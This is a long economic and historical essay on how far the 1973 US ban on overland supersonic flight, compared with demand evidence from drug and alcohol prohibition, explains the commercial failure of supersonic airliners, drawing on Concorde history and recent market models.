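If people break a rule to get a product, and pay more than it would cost legally or risk prison to do so, the restriction must be holding back some demand. But the amount they buy is a poor guide to how large a legal market would be.

*Marijuana on Main Street*, by Jacobi and Sovinsky, estimates legal demand for marijuana from Australian household surveys in 2001, 2004 and 2007, which asked people whether they used the drug and how easily they could get it. By the study's main definition, 53% had access. About 13% of all respondents had used marijuana in the past year, or roughly a quarter of those with access. The 13% understates legal demand because some people who would use marijuana cannot find it or do not want to break the law, while the quarter is too high because people who want the drug most try hardest to find a supplier. Jacobi and Sovinsky corrected for both biases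 and estimated that 19.4% would use marijuana if it were legal and easy to buy.

Their model's prediction was close to one real outcome. For a population the size of Colorado's, it predicted about $61.5 million a year in tax revenue after losses to the black market, and Colorado collected $56.1 million from recreational marijuana sales in 2014. This comparison covers only one year in one state, but few estimates of a banned market are ever checked against real data.

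Alcohol under Prohibition is harder to measure because nobody recorded prices or quantities. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70% while the ban was still in force. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, which allows for other influences on drinking, concludes that the ban had a modest overall effect and may even have increased drinking. Both results imply that many people still wanted alcohol, but they differ widely on how much drinking the ban prevented.

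Illegal use of a restricted technology is also weak evidence of how much value a company could capture from it, because the money goes to smugglers and not to a company that could lobby openly. Some technologies are too conspicuous to use illegally. An airline cannot hide regular flights, so the absence of illegal flights is no evidence that passengers don't want them.

#### Repeal

Repeal seems to offer the most direct test of what a restriction did, but governments choose when to repeal, often in response to the conditions that researchers want to explain. *Unnatural Experiments*, a study of workers' compensation in American states, treats this as a central difficulty in estimating a policy's effects by comparing states. If a technology was already becoming more valuable and its makers won repeal as a result, its later success will make the restriction look more damaging than it was.

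States may change cigarette and beer taxes in response to smoking or drinking, which distorts estimates of how the taxes affect sales. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments* used the timing of state elections to isolate tax changes that had little to do with demand. Its results differed considerably from those of the usual method, which shows that the error can be large.

Use may stay low at first after a restriction is lifted, even if the restriction had reduced it. Miron and Zwiebel found that Americans drank about as much just after Prohibition as in its last years, and that consumption returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level only later. Comparing only the years just before and after repeal would wrongly suggest that the ban had not been reducing drinking. Unlike drinkers, manufacturers may also need years to recover skills. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*,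 found that an aircraft maker's production experience loses value over time, and that only part of it carries over to the next generation of aircraft.

Some evidence suggests that skills survive an interruption. The Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* describes strikes at the makers of two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. However, managers had stayed at work and kept their knowledge of the process. After a restriction lasting decades, they would have left too.

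### When two tests disagree

An invented country has ten similar rivers, and the wake from fast ferries damages their banks. A law bans the ferries from eight of the rivers. Ageing fast ferries still run on the other two, earning $2 million a year per river after running costs. The yard that built them has closed, so any expansion would need a new design, which would cost $30 million a year to finance.

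Earnings on the rivers without a ban suggest that the ferry is a poor business. At $2 million a river, all ten rivers would bring in $20 million, less than the $30 million cost of the new design. But a model run without the ban predicts that new ferries would be faster and more comfortable and would earn $8 million a river. That is $80 million in all, or $50 million after the cost of the design.

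It is better to ask whether each result would have been different if the other explanation were true than to average the two answers. If the model is right about the new ferry, the ferry would earn $16 million a year with only two rivers open. That is far less than its $30 million cost, so nobody would build it, and the old boats would go on earning $2 million a river. We should therefore expect poor earnings on the open rivers under either explanation, so they are hardly evidence against the model.

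The model could still be wrong, mainly because nobody has observed the $8 million a river that it forecasts for the new ferry. The ferry would break even at $3 million a river, so without the ban it would be a bad business only if it earned over 60% less than forecast. Fares on fast trains along the same valleys can help test this. If they imply earnings of $7 million a river, the forecast was a little high, but the ferry would still be profitable without the ban. If they imply only $2.5 million, the ferry would have lost money even without the ban.

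### How much of the shortfall, and how large a market

It is often more useful to ask how much of a technology's shortfall is due to the restriction than to ask whether the restriction or the low value came first. The shortfall is the gap between what the technology earns and what someone thinks it should earn. A technology can have modest prospects when officials restrict it and then lose most of what it would have earned. In that case the low value came first, but the restriction caused most of the later loss.

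At $7 million a river, the ferry would earn $70 million without the ban, or $40 million after paying for the design. With the ban it earns $4 million, so the ban has destroyed 90% of its potential value. If overcoming the riverside landowners would take an industry earning $400 million a year, the ferry is $396 million short, and the ban accounts for only $36 million of that, or about 9%. Most of the shortfall exists because the country has only ten rivers and a limited number of people who want to cross them quickly.

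The 90% and the 9% describe the same ban. The 90% is evidence against the claim that the ban did no commercial harm. The 9% matters for the demand-pull prediction because it shows that the ferry would have been too small to defeat its opponents even in an open market. A large percentage change can hide how small a market is. Jacobi and Sovinsky estimate that legalizing marijuana would increase the number of users by 48%, but four out of five Australians would still not use it.

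## Supersonic airliners before and under the 1973 ban

Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the overland ban took effect. Officials, manufacturers and airlines had been planning around limits on sonic booms for years before the FAA adopted a rule, so the order of events does not show that the aircraft was simply a bad investment.

### From Kennedy's announcement to the oil shock

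The American programme began as an answer to Concorde, which Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build together. On June 4, 1963, Pan Am announced that it had taken options on six Concordes, which reserved places in the production line without committing the airline to buy. The next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop its own supersonic airliner. Drawing on the archives of the FAA and the presidential committees, Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, found that Kennedy already had a recommendation to go ahead and that Pan Am's plans hurried his decision.

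Kennedy offered to have the government pay 75% of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, up to $750 million, if industry paid the rest. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), four of the leading engine and aircraft companies told the FAA within two weeks that they did not think they could take part on those terms. The government later raised its share to 90%.

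Kennedy's proposal limited the sonic boom to 2 pounds per square foot while the aircraft accelerated and 1.5 while it cruised, in the hope that people would tolerate that much. The FAA tested this in 1964 by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the scientists who advised on the project and fought it, reports that 73% of the residents polled at the end thought they could learn to live with such booms, but that more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed compensation for broken glass and plaster.

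Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a wing that pivoted in flight. The pivoting machinery proved too heavy, and in October 1968 the company switched to a fixed wing. President Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme in early 1969, and both were unfavourable. He decided in September to continue anyway, but his transportation secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States.

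The FAA proposed the overland ban on April 10, 1970. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding for the American supersonic airliner. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate ended it for good. By then it had cost about $1 billion.

Concorde's American customers left in early 1973. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* reported that Pan Am was giving up seven options, and that the managers of Trans World Airlines (TWA) would recommend letting six more expire. Lufthansa did not intend to use its three options unless the manufacturers drastically redesigned the aircraft. On February 1 the British aerospace minister, Michael Heseltine, told Parliament he hoped both American airlines would order Concorde later (Hansard, 1973), but neither did. The FAA adopted the ban as a final rule on March 27, and it took effect a month later, before the oil shock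 in October.

The oil shock therefore came too late to explain the cancellations, but it may well explain why other airlines did not order Concorde afterwards. Travel Radar's *The One and Only Concorde; Part Two* (2021) also blames the stock-market crash of 1973–74 and development costs of more than six times the original estimate. The ban, the oil shock and the crash all came within about a year, so later sales figures cannot show how much damage each did.

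### What airlines and officials expected

On the day the FAA adopted the final rule, AFP (1973) described it as long expected. The proposal had been public for nearly three years when Pan Am and TWA withdrew. When Congress voted in 1971, the proposal had been public for almost a year and the Nixon administration's promise was eighteen months old. Congress was refusing money for an aircraft that already had little prospect of flying supersonically over land, so its vote is weak evidence of what the aircraft would have been worth with that market open.

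Forecasters had allowed for limits on booms even earlier. By August 1965, a Pentagon economic task force under Stephen Enke, an economist, was estimating sales on restricted routes. Chatham and Huddle (1971), in *The Supersonic Transport*, a study for Congress that shares its title with the case history, report that all the market studies they reviewed assumed no booms over populated areas. But according to the case history, the FAA went on basing many of its economic analyses on supersonic flight over land. Both accounts could be right if the agency was cautious in its main sales forecasts and more hopeful in other analyses. The director of its programme still believed in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom.

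The most useful evidence about value therefore comes from 1963, when officials still hoped that the public would tolerate overland flights. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. That summer, the four companies objected to paying a quarter of the cost. Both facts support the low-value explanation better than the 1971 vote does.

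There may have been other reasons for the companies' reluctance. The industry argued that developing the aircraft would cost far more than the combined net worth of the divisions that would have to build it. Airlines had just committed several billion dollars to their first jets and would soon be paying for the Boeing 747. Bugos thinks they would probably have waited at least another 10 to 15 years if left to themselves. An investment can be worthwhile but too large, or too early, for the only firms able to make it. When public money stopped in 1971, supporters tried to continue commercially but could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or financiers. By then, however, investors also had to consider the proposed ban.

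The airlines' deposits are a better guide to demand than their statements. By June 1967, 26 airlines had reserved 112 places in the American production line, with a refundable deposit of $200,000 each. The deposit then rose to $750,000, which the airline would lose if the project failed, and airlines made only ten more reservations in the next four years. Some of the interest was real, since nine American airlines also put in $51 million at their own risk, about 5% of what the programme eventually cost.

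Much of the interest was also defensive, with each airline wanting a supersonic aircraft largely because a rival might get one. Pan Am's president, Juan Trippe, told a presidential committee in 1966 that Concorde was "more or less a loss leader for advertising purposes", but that his airline would be in trouble on any route where it lacked one. TWA's president said that Concorde had "lousy seat-mile economics" and that his company "would love to skip" it, but might have to buy it if the American aircraft fell further behind. This fits the way the options collapsed in 1973, when Pan Am announced that it would not buy Concorde and TWA did the same minutes later. The long list of options in the 1960s therefore overstated what airlines expected to earn from the aircraft.

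### Forecasts for a market without overland flights

Most forecasters in these years expected supersonic airliners to sell well even if they had to slow down over land. The last row of the table comes from *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, part of a 1980 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress.

| Forecast | Aircraft | By | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
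| Enke's group, 1965 | About 100 American | 1985 | Booms restrict the routes; Concorde takes about a quarter of these sales |
| FAA, 1967 | 500 American | 1990 | No booms over populated areas |
| Charles River Associates, 1967 | 805 American | 1990 | No booms over populated areas |
| Boeing, 1969, as later updated | 515 American | 1990 | 142 international routes, economy fares, traffic six times its 1968 level |
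| Estimates for Concorde, reported in 1971 | 200 to 400 | 1990 | No booms over populated areas |
| OTA, 1980 | 300 to 500 of a new type | 2010 | Ocean routes only; faster flights attract no extra travellers |

Airlines eventually flew 14 Concordes, and nobody built the American aircraft or the new type that OTA had in mind.

The forecasters had already allowed for the loss of overland flights, so other errors must explain why sales fell so far short of their figures. Boeing forecast a sixfold increase in traffic, which required growth of about 8.5% a year for 22 years. Its plan to charge economy fares depended on estimates of running costs that the oil shock soon made too low. Several of the forecasters also wanted the aircraft to succeed. The FAA ran the programme, Boeing hoped to sell the aircraft, and OTA based its estimate partly on working papers by Boeing, Lockheed and Douglas. Enke,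 a sceptic whose group reported to a sceptical defence secretary, expected a fifth as many sales as the FAA did.

That difference decided whether the government would recover its money, which an FAA official said would take 300 sales, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. With 500 sales the programme would have repaid the taxpayer even without supersonic flights over land, but with 100 it would have lost most of the money.

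Anyone who blames the ban therefore has to reject the optimistic forecasts. If ocean routes could have supported 500 aircraft, the ban left room for a successful business, and something else prevented it. If Enke was nearer the truth, the ocean market was too small to repay the cost of development, and overland routes might have made up the difference. Those routes were busy. American airlines flew 125 billion passenger-miles in 1969, 96 billion of them on domestic routes by Chatham and Huddle's figures. But many domestic trips are too short for a faster aircraft to save much time, and those totals do not show how many passengers would have paid extra on the longer ones.

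The fleet forecasts that Chatham and Huddle collected all assume a restriction, so comparing them cannot show how many sales the restriction prevented. Enke's group did consider unrestricted routes and concluded that Concorde would then offer the larger American aircraft little competition. This suggests that the group expected the American aircraft to gain most if routes were unrestricted.

### The boom as a common cause

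Shock waves would have made supersonic flight less valuable even if the FAA had never banned it, because the engines must burn extra fuel to supply the energy that creates them. The same shock waves produce the noise on the ground that led to the ban. Airlines pay for the extra fuel even over the ocean, where the noise bothers few people.

A quieter aircraft is also more expensive to run. In October 1966 the FAA's programme director asked Boeing how much performance its design had given up to limit the sonic boom. Boeing (1966) first considered an aircraft for ocean routes with no limit on noise. The company found that it could keep the wing and engines of its existing design and raise the weight from 675,000 to 825,000 pounds. The heavier aircraft would carry the same payload about 500 nautical miles further, so it could connect more pairs of cities, but it would need longer runways.

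Boeing then considered a domestic airliner quiet enough to fly over inhabited areas. With the boom limited to 1.2 pounds per square foot, a little less than the average in Oklahoma City, direct operating costs would be about 60% higher than for the ordinary jets of the mid-1970s. Relaxing the limit to 1.6 pounds reduced the difference to 35%. Passengers would pay something for the time saved, but Boeing still saw only a small probability of a market. These were quick calculations, and Boeing deliberately used optimistic assumptions about the technology. A noise limit in place of the ban would not have saved the airliner of the 1960s, and the limit that the FAA proposed in 2026 is less than a tenth of Boeing's 1.2-pound limit.

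The remaining option was to fly a loud aircraft over land and compensate people for the damage. The Oklahoma City test gives a rough idea of the cost. Payments there came to $218,000 for about 1,200 booms over 300,000 people, or roughly $180 a boom. A coast-to-coast flight with a boom strip 50 miles wide might have passed over eight million people. At the same rate per person, compensation would have been nearly $5,000, on top of the roughly $18,000 that the government estimated such a flight would cost to run. The true figure could be lower, since weak plaster breaks only once, or higher, since the finished aircraft would have been louder than those in the test. Even without a ban, the boom would have reduced an airline's profits if courts had made the airline pay.

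The sonic boom was therefore only a partial common cause of the ban and the aircraft's low commercial value. The boom mostly annoys people who are not on the aircraft, so an airline could have ignored their annoyance and kept the revenue if there had been no ban and it had not had to pay compensation. The loss of that revenue is due to the ban, even if the ban was fully justified.

The expected ban also left less reason to limit the boom, since the aircraft would have to slow down over land anyway, and the louder boom in turn strengthened opposition to overland flights. When Boeing's pivoting wing failed, the FAA could accept a less economical aircraft of the original size, accept a larger one with a stronger boom, or cancel the project. It chose the larger one. An official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The new design weighed 750,000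 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and its boom would have reached 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder or an explosion at close range.

### Concorde over the Atlantic

Concorde is nearly the only evidence of what a supersonic airliner could earn on the ocean routes that the ban left open. Its planners had wanted an Atlantic aircraft long before the ban. A British committee had recommended about 150 seats and enough range to cross the Atlantic without stopping (Owen, 2002, *Concorde revisited*). The ban therefore did not force Concorde onto a route it was unsuited for.

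However, the market that remained open was smaller than a map suggests. EBSCO gives Concorde's range as 4,000 miles, too short to fly non-stop from California to Japan. The first flights went from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar, and a service to Washington followed in May 1976. A dispute over airport noise kept Concorde out of New York, the most valuable destination, until November 1977. Most of the other scheduled routes closed within a few years.

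Concorde was also expensive to run. In December 1970 the US Department of Transportation, which had an interest in making the American design look good, compared the aircraft on flights of 2,644 miles.

| Cost per seat-mile (cents) | American design | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (mainly fuel, crew, maintenance and the aircraft itself) | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.93 |
| Indirect (such as passenger service) | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
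| Total | 2.42 | 2.79 | 2.33 |

These estimates, which predate the oil shock, make a seat on Concorde 20% more expensive to provide than a seat on a 747. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 that carried three or four times as many passengers. Its speed allowed it to make more trips, but its cabin was so small that, by Chatham and Huddle's figures, it would still produce about a quarter fewer seat-miles an hour than a 747. The American design would have produced more than twice as many as a 747, so Concorde's results are a poor guide to how it would have done.

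Boeing had planned to fill its supersonic airliner at economy fares, but Concorde depended on passengers who would pay far more. In the late 1990s a return ticket on Concorde between London and New York cost about $8,000. British Airways took over its Concordes from the government very cheaply in 1984 and ran them at an operating profit for much of the time afterwards. Fares covered fuel, crews and maintenance because enough passengers on one of the world's busiest business routes would pay to save three or four hours.

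Those profits do not show that anyone could have made money by building the aircraft. By the middle of 1968 the British and French governments had committed over $2 billion to Concorde in subsidies, loans and guarantees. That is more than $140 million for each of the 14 aircraft that entered airline service. The price in 1971 was about $28 million, according to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*. Even ten times as many sales, or 140, would have been below the lowest forecast of 200.

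The test of uses left open therefore favours the low-value explanation, with two reservations. First, the routes left open and those closed by the ban shared development costs, and airlines deciding whether to buy Concorde had to consider their whole network. An aircraft that could cross both the Atlantic and the United States at full speed would have been easier to keep busy than one that could only do the first. Second, British Airways and Air France had only 14 aircraft to support, which raised the cost per aircraft of spare parts, training and engineering. After a crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, both airlines spent heavily on modifications, but demand was weak when flights resumed, and they retired the fleet in 2003.

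The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, provides a small test of service over land. It began carrying passengers in November 1977, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* describes it as cramped, noisy and unreliable, and the authorities grounded it soon after a fire in flight the following year. It failed despite having a route over land, but because the aircraft was bad, we can learn little from its failure about what passengers would have paid to cross the United States in a good one.

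### Aircraft that nobody built

The best evidence that the ban discouraged investment concerns smaller aircraft than Concorde. The final rule, printed in the Federal Register on March 28, 1973, summarizes the public comments on the proposal and the FAA's replies. One commenter warned that a flat ban would make it "unrealistic" to seek financing for small supersonic aircraft. A company would have to pay for designs, models, a prototype and tests before it could begin to find out whether regulators would accept the boom.

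The FAA did not deny this. It replied that companies would have to weigh the risk against the potential market until somebody could demonstrate an acceptable boom, and that the public should not bear the risk for them. It added that none of the industry comments asking it to allow "acceptable" booms gave evidence of what level would be acceptable.

The comment was a prediction, probably by someone with a commercial interest, and it does not prove that investors would have funded the work without the ban. But it describes how a restriction could lower a technology's value, and the regulator accepted that the risk was real. The ban probably did more harm to small aircraft than to large ones, because customers buy business jets partly to fly between any two cities, and most such trips cross land.

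The ban may have prevented a second generation of large supersonic airliners. In May 1970 an American official reported that the Europeans were considering a new Concorde, similar to the American design in size and economic performance. It might have avoided the first Concorde's main commercial faults, a small cabin and a high cost per seat. The manufacturers sold so few of the first Concorde that they had neither the income nor the customers to justify building another. Without the ban, more orders might have given them a reason to try. But a larger Concorde would have been heavier and probably louder, so it could have flown supersonically over land only if people on the ground had agreed to put up with more noise than residents of Oklahoma City had.

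## What supersonic flight would be worth without the ban

No airline has carried passengers across the United States faster than sound, so any estimate of what the ban costs has to come from a model. In most of the recent models, a ban over land removes a large part of the market. The models differ on how big the market would be without the ban, and on whether the remaining ocean routes could pay for a new aircraft.

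### Putting a price on an hour

In *Global Environmental Impact of Supersonic Cruise Aircraft in the Stratosphere* (2021), Speth, Eastham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) forecast the 2035 market for eight hypothetical supersonic airliners. They made the forecasts under a NASA contract, mainly to estimate damage to the ozone layer and the climate.

Their model starts from the airline schedules of 2015 and scales them up with a Boeing forecast of traffic. On each route it compares the cost of a supersonic seat with the average cost of a seat on an ordinary jet, including the return that an airline's investors expect. A passenger switches if

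extra cost of the supersonic seat ≤ value of an hour × hours saved

Some people value an hour far more than others do. The researchers began with official American medians of about $33 an hour for leisure travellers and $60 for business travellers. They then used incomes at both ends of each route to estimate how many passengers value their time at far more than the median. They also assumed that people value an hour more on a longer trip, and that faster flights would lead some customers to travel more often.

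The standard aircraft in the study has 60 seats and cruises at Mach 1.6. Its extra cost was $185 to $281 per hour saved, so its customers would value their time at three to five times the business median, before any growth in incomes. A route counts only if it can fill at least one flight every weekday. It also needs long runways, and one of its airports must have enough supersonic traffic to keep four aircraft busy for 12 hours a day.

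A ban over land reduces the hours saved without reducing the extra cost by much. Suppose a supersonic seat costs $750 more than an ordinary one and saves three hours, which works out to $250 per hour saved. If the aircraft must slow down for half the route, it saves an hour and a half for about the same $750, and only the far smaller number of people who value an hour at $500 or more will buy a ticket. If there are too few of them to fill a daily flight, the airline drops the route and loses them too.

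The model allows aircraft to fly around land. Between New York and Mexico City, for instance, the modelled detour over the sea is longer for passengers who value an hour at $500 than for those who value it at $50. But a detour burns more fuel and loses some of the time saved by flying supersonic.

### Forecasts with and without a ban

The forecast fleet ranged from 130 to 870 aircraft across the eight designs if they could fly anywhere at full speed. *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (Rutherford, Eastham and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with several of the same MIT researchers, gives a figure of 440 to 470 for a design close to the standard one. A ban on supersonic flight over land reduced that forecast by 80 to 95%, to roughly 22 to 94 aircraft.

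That is the effect of a ban over all land, but the American rule covers only the United States. About 36% of the standard aircraft's flights would serve North America, so repealing the rule would recover only part of the lost market unless other governments followed. Rutherford and colleagues report that European governments have strongly resisted American efforts to agree international standards for supersonic aircraft.

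In their own paper, they ran the market model again with two aircraft based on real projects. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that works to reduce transport emissions, published the paper in January 2022. The smaller aircraft has 15 seats and flies at Mach 1.4, like a business jet that the American company Aerion had been developing. The larger has 75 seats and flies at Mach 1.7, like the Overture, the airliner planned by the start-up Boom Supersonic. With no restrictions, the model predicted a fleet of about 130 of the smaller aircraft or 240 of the larger in 2035. The smaller aircraft would provide 0.1% as many seat-kilometres (one seat flown one kilometre) as ordinary airlines, and the larger would provide 0.6%.

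The forecast for a mid-sized airliner fell by almost half between two papers that used nearly the same method. One likely reason is that the newer design is heavier, at about 2.5 tonnes per seat at take-off compared with about 2 tonnes for the older one. The researchers had also made their model of aircraft performance more realistic. Most of the uncertainty about potential value concerns the aircraft, which nobody has built, rather than the passengers.

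The ICCT paper's main finding is that "noise and climate constraints" would shrink the market by 95 to 100%. The paper tested an overland ban and expensive fuel separately, so that range is not their combined effect.

| Ban over land? | Fuel | 75-seat fleet, middle assumptions | 75-seat fleet, favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary jet fuel | 230 to 240 | Larger than 240 |
| Yes | Ordinary jet fuel | Virtually none | 95% smaller than with no ban |
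| No | Synthetic | Virtually none | 99% smaller than with ordinary fuel |

The ban alone therefore eliminates the market under the middle assumptions. Even under the favourable assumptions, it leaves only one aircraft in twenty. Those assumptions are at the 90th percentile of 2,187 combinations of fuel prices, incomes and other unknowns.

Even without a ban, the synthetic fuel, made from captured carbon and renewable electricity, would reduce sales at least as much as the ban does. It is forecast to cost $3.30 a kilogram, against $1.00 for ordinary fuel, and supersonic aircraft would burn seven to nine times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as the ordinary fleet. United Airlines, one of Boom's customers, has promised to fly the Overture on sustainable fuel, and Boom is particularly interested in the synthetic kind. If airlines used only that fuel, at close to the forecast price, repealing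 the ban would make almost no difference to sales.

The ICCT wants emissions standards for supersonic aircraft and opposes subsidies for their fuel. But the MIT team did the market modelling, and its earlier report for NASA, which has no such agenda, found a similar loss from the ban. The two papers don't independently confirm each other, since any mistake in their shared model would appear in both.

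### Spreading the cost of development

Even if a fleet of 22 to 94 aircraft could fly profitably, it might never be built, because somebody would have to pay to design it. *Independent Market Study* (Mullins and Lehmer 2021) lists development costs for past airliners in 2020 dollars. They range from $9 billion for the Boeing 777 to $36 billion for the 787, with Concorde at $15 billion to $22 billion. Companies working on Mach 2 aircraft have reportedly predicted less than $10 billion, although nobody has verified this. The table uses $10 billion and $20 billion as illustrative development costs.

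| Aircraft sold | Development cost per aircraft, $10 billion programme | Development cost per aircraft, $20 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 470 (no ban) | $21 million | $43 million |
| 440 (no ban) | $23 million | $45 million |
| 94 (ban, smaller loss) | $106 million | $213 million |
| 22 (ban, larger loss) | $455 million | $909 million |

Mullins and Lehmer assume that a 50-seat Mach 2 aircraft would cost $200 million to build. Spread across the fleet, a $10 billion development programme would add about a tenth to that without a ban and at least half with one. If the ban held the fleet to the lower figure of 22 aircraft, it would more than triple the total. These sums leave out interest, so the real cost would be higher. They also count only the fleet flying in 2035, though a manufacturer might go on selling for years. If sales eventually doubled, the development cost per aircraft would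 halve, but with 44 aircraft instead of 22 it would still be $227 million, more than the cost of building each one.

The MIT model sets the capital cost of a supersonic aircraft at two to four and a half times that of an ordinary one, however many the manufacturer sells. Airlines in the model therefore pay the same price per aircraft whether the fleet is 22 or 470. In reality, a smaller fleet would raise the price of each aircraft, which would raise fares and shrink the fleet further. The real market under a worldwide ban could easily be zero, as with the new ferry in the earlier example.

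The same omission also makes the market without a ban look better than it would be, though to a lesser degree. Speth and colleagues note that Concorde's capital cost was about seven times that of an ordinary jet, but they chose lower multiples because they assumed that design and manufacturing have improved since.

By these estimates, the ban removes most of the commercial value of supersonic airliners, but that value would be modest even without the ban. Manufacturers of ordinary airliners generally want to sell at least 500 of a type, according to Mullins and Lehmer, though one supersonic developer hopes to manage with about 100. A forecast of 440 to 470 sales is slightly below 500, and a forecast of 240 is less than half of it. Without the ban, the market might support one manufacturer, but even the most successful of the eight designs would provide only about 2.5% of the world's airline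 seat-kilometres.

### Why another study found the oceans sufficient

NASA's *TO36 Hypersonic Study* (2021), by the consultants Deloitte and the engineering firm SEI, was much more optimistic. It found enough passengers on ocean routes alone to support a service at every speed it examined, from Mach 2 upwards. The best prospects were aircraft with 20 to 50 seats and a range of 4,000 to 4,500 nautical miles. Several such designs would earn manufacturers and airlines more than 25% a year, some with fares below $3,500 each way between New York and London.

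If this is right, the ban has not prevented a viable business, and something else must explain why there are no supersonic airliners. The ICCT paper, published less than a year later, found almost no business left under the same restriction. Most of the difference seems to come from the two groups' assumptions about customers.

Deloitte's consultants surveyed people about how much they would pay to arrive sooner. People often overstate what they would pay when they don't have to spend the money. The MIT researchers inferred the value of time from incomes and official figures, which is more cautious but less specific to the product. The consultants' tests showed that returns depended more on the number of passengers than on fuel prices, engine costs or government help, so their conclusion depends heavily on the survey.

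The MIT model may instead underestimate demand because it compares a supersonic seat with the average seat on an ordinary jet. By its figures, a supersonic seat from New York to London costs about 2.4 times as much to provide. That is a steep increase for an economy passenger, but a business-class passenger may already be paying more than that. A model that starts with business-class passengers will produce a much higher estimate of demand. How much higher depends on whether they would give up a bed for a narrower seat and a shorter flight.

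The aircraft differ too. At Mach 2, a passenger saves about seven hours on a return trip between New York and London. The ICCT's large aircraft, at Mach 1.7, saves four and a half hours on a return trip, though over a shorter average distance. The consultants also counted on sales to private owners and charter companies, and assumed that the US government would buy the first 20 aircraft. They say the business could succeed without government support, but a guaranteed first customer removes much of the risk that has stopped manufacturers in the past.

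NASA's study also seems inconsistent. It ranks sonic boom restrictions as the most serious of 15 challenges and calls them a "barrier", a word it reserves for problems that could stop the market from starting. But the restrictions could not do that if ocean routes alone were enough to start one. The study notes that more people fly between Los Angeles and New York than between New York and London, so the consultants evidently thought that land routes would add a great deal. Their model left out land routes, so it cannot show how much.

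The study by Mullins and Lehmer, which NASA commissioned at the same time, does not support the ocean-only finding, though it is sometimes read that way. Its most promising routes include London to Dubai and Frankfurt to Delhi, which cross a lot of land, and it lists the ban on overland flight as one of six priority barriers. In its best case, a Mach 3 aircraft would leave manufacturers $24 billion for development after all other costs, which would have covered any of the past programmes the study lists except the 787.

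Small changes in the study's assumptions would greatly reduce this surplus. Raising the discount rate, which reflects how much investors want for waiting, from 7% to 8% would remove $6 billion. Raising the Mach 3 aircraft's assumed fuel use per seat-mile from five and a half times that of an ordinary aircraft to six times would remove another $5 billion. If the two effects simply add, they take away nearly half of the development budget.

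NASA funds research into high-speed flight, so it had reason to hope for a market. Both teams of consultants relied partly on interviews with companies that want to build the aircraft. The optimistic forecasts of the 1960s had similar origins. That history is a reason to trust the ocean-only finding less than the MIT result, but not to dismiss it, because the MIT model may well undercount business-class passengers.

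### The ban compared with a noise limit

The MIT comparison is between a ban and complete freedom to fly a loud aircraft over any city at full speed, which no government is offering. If the alternative to the ban is a limit on noise, it is useful to ask how well a quiet aircraft would sell.

Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argue in *Make America Boom Again* (2016) that the ban deterred companies from developing supersonic aircraft and that the government should replace it with a noise standard. Their paper was published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. A manufacturer that spends heavily on softening the sonic boom gains no new routes under the ban, which limits speed regardless of noise, but could gain them under a noise standard.

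The argument about incentives is sound, and it matches the warning about financing that the FAA received before it adopted the rule. How much development the ban prevented is less clear. Aerion, Exosonic and Spike all worked on quieter aircraft while the ban was in force, and NASA paid Lockheed Martin to build the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to turn the boom into a soft thump. Aerion suspended operations in 2021 because it could not raise enough capital. Part of its expense was a new engine, which it would have needed under any rule, but a larger legal market might have made the capital easier to raise.

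A quiet aircraft also gives up some performance. Li, Geiselhart and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center study this trade-off in *Using Global Market Demand Analysis to Guide Conceptual Design of Low-Boom Supersonic Transports*. They forecast demand in 2045 for four quiet 50-seat designs, assuming regulators let them fly over land at Mach 1.7 or 1.8. Airlines would need 355 to 560 aircraft, depending on the design.

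In their model, unlike the MIT one, the price of an aircraft falls as the manufacturer sells more. The design that sells 560 aircraft in the model would cost $169 million each, and the one that sells 355 would cost $191 million, although differences in weight and engines may explain some of the gap.

They also describe an earlier result from the same model, which compared two quiet aircraft that could cruise supersonically over land with a louder, more efficient one that had to slow to around the speed of sound there. The louder aircraft attracted about 17% more passengers than one of the quiet designs and about 22% fewer than the other. If the alternative is a realistic quiet aircraft, the restriction might therefore reduce passenger numbers by about a fifth or not at all.

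This is far from the MIT figure of 80 to 95%. A study of a 50-seat Japanese design falls in between, with demand dropping by about half when booms were kept off the land. The study assumed what share of premium passengers would switch and adjusted that share for influences such as the time saved. The MIT model also raises the fare when a detour or a slow stretch makes the trip more expensive, which is probably one reason it finds a larger loss. The Japanese aircraft was not designed for restricted routes either, so one that was might have lost less demand.

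The NASA results are better for ranking designs than for predicting sales, because the model is very sensitive to a small change in speed. When Li and colleagues artificially raised one design's speed over land from Mach 1.7 to Mach 1.8 and changed nothing else, its passenger numbers rose by 57%. The extra speed saved each traveller only a few minutes, but it let each aircraft fit in more flights before returning to base. The researchers warn that other scheduling rules could make the effect much smaller.

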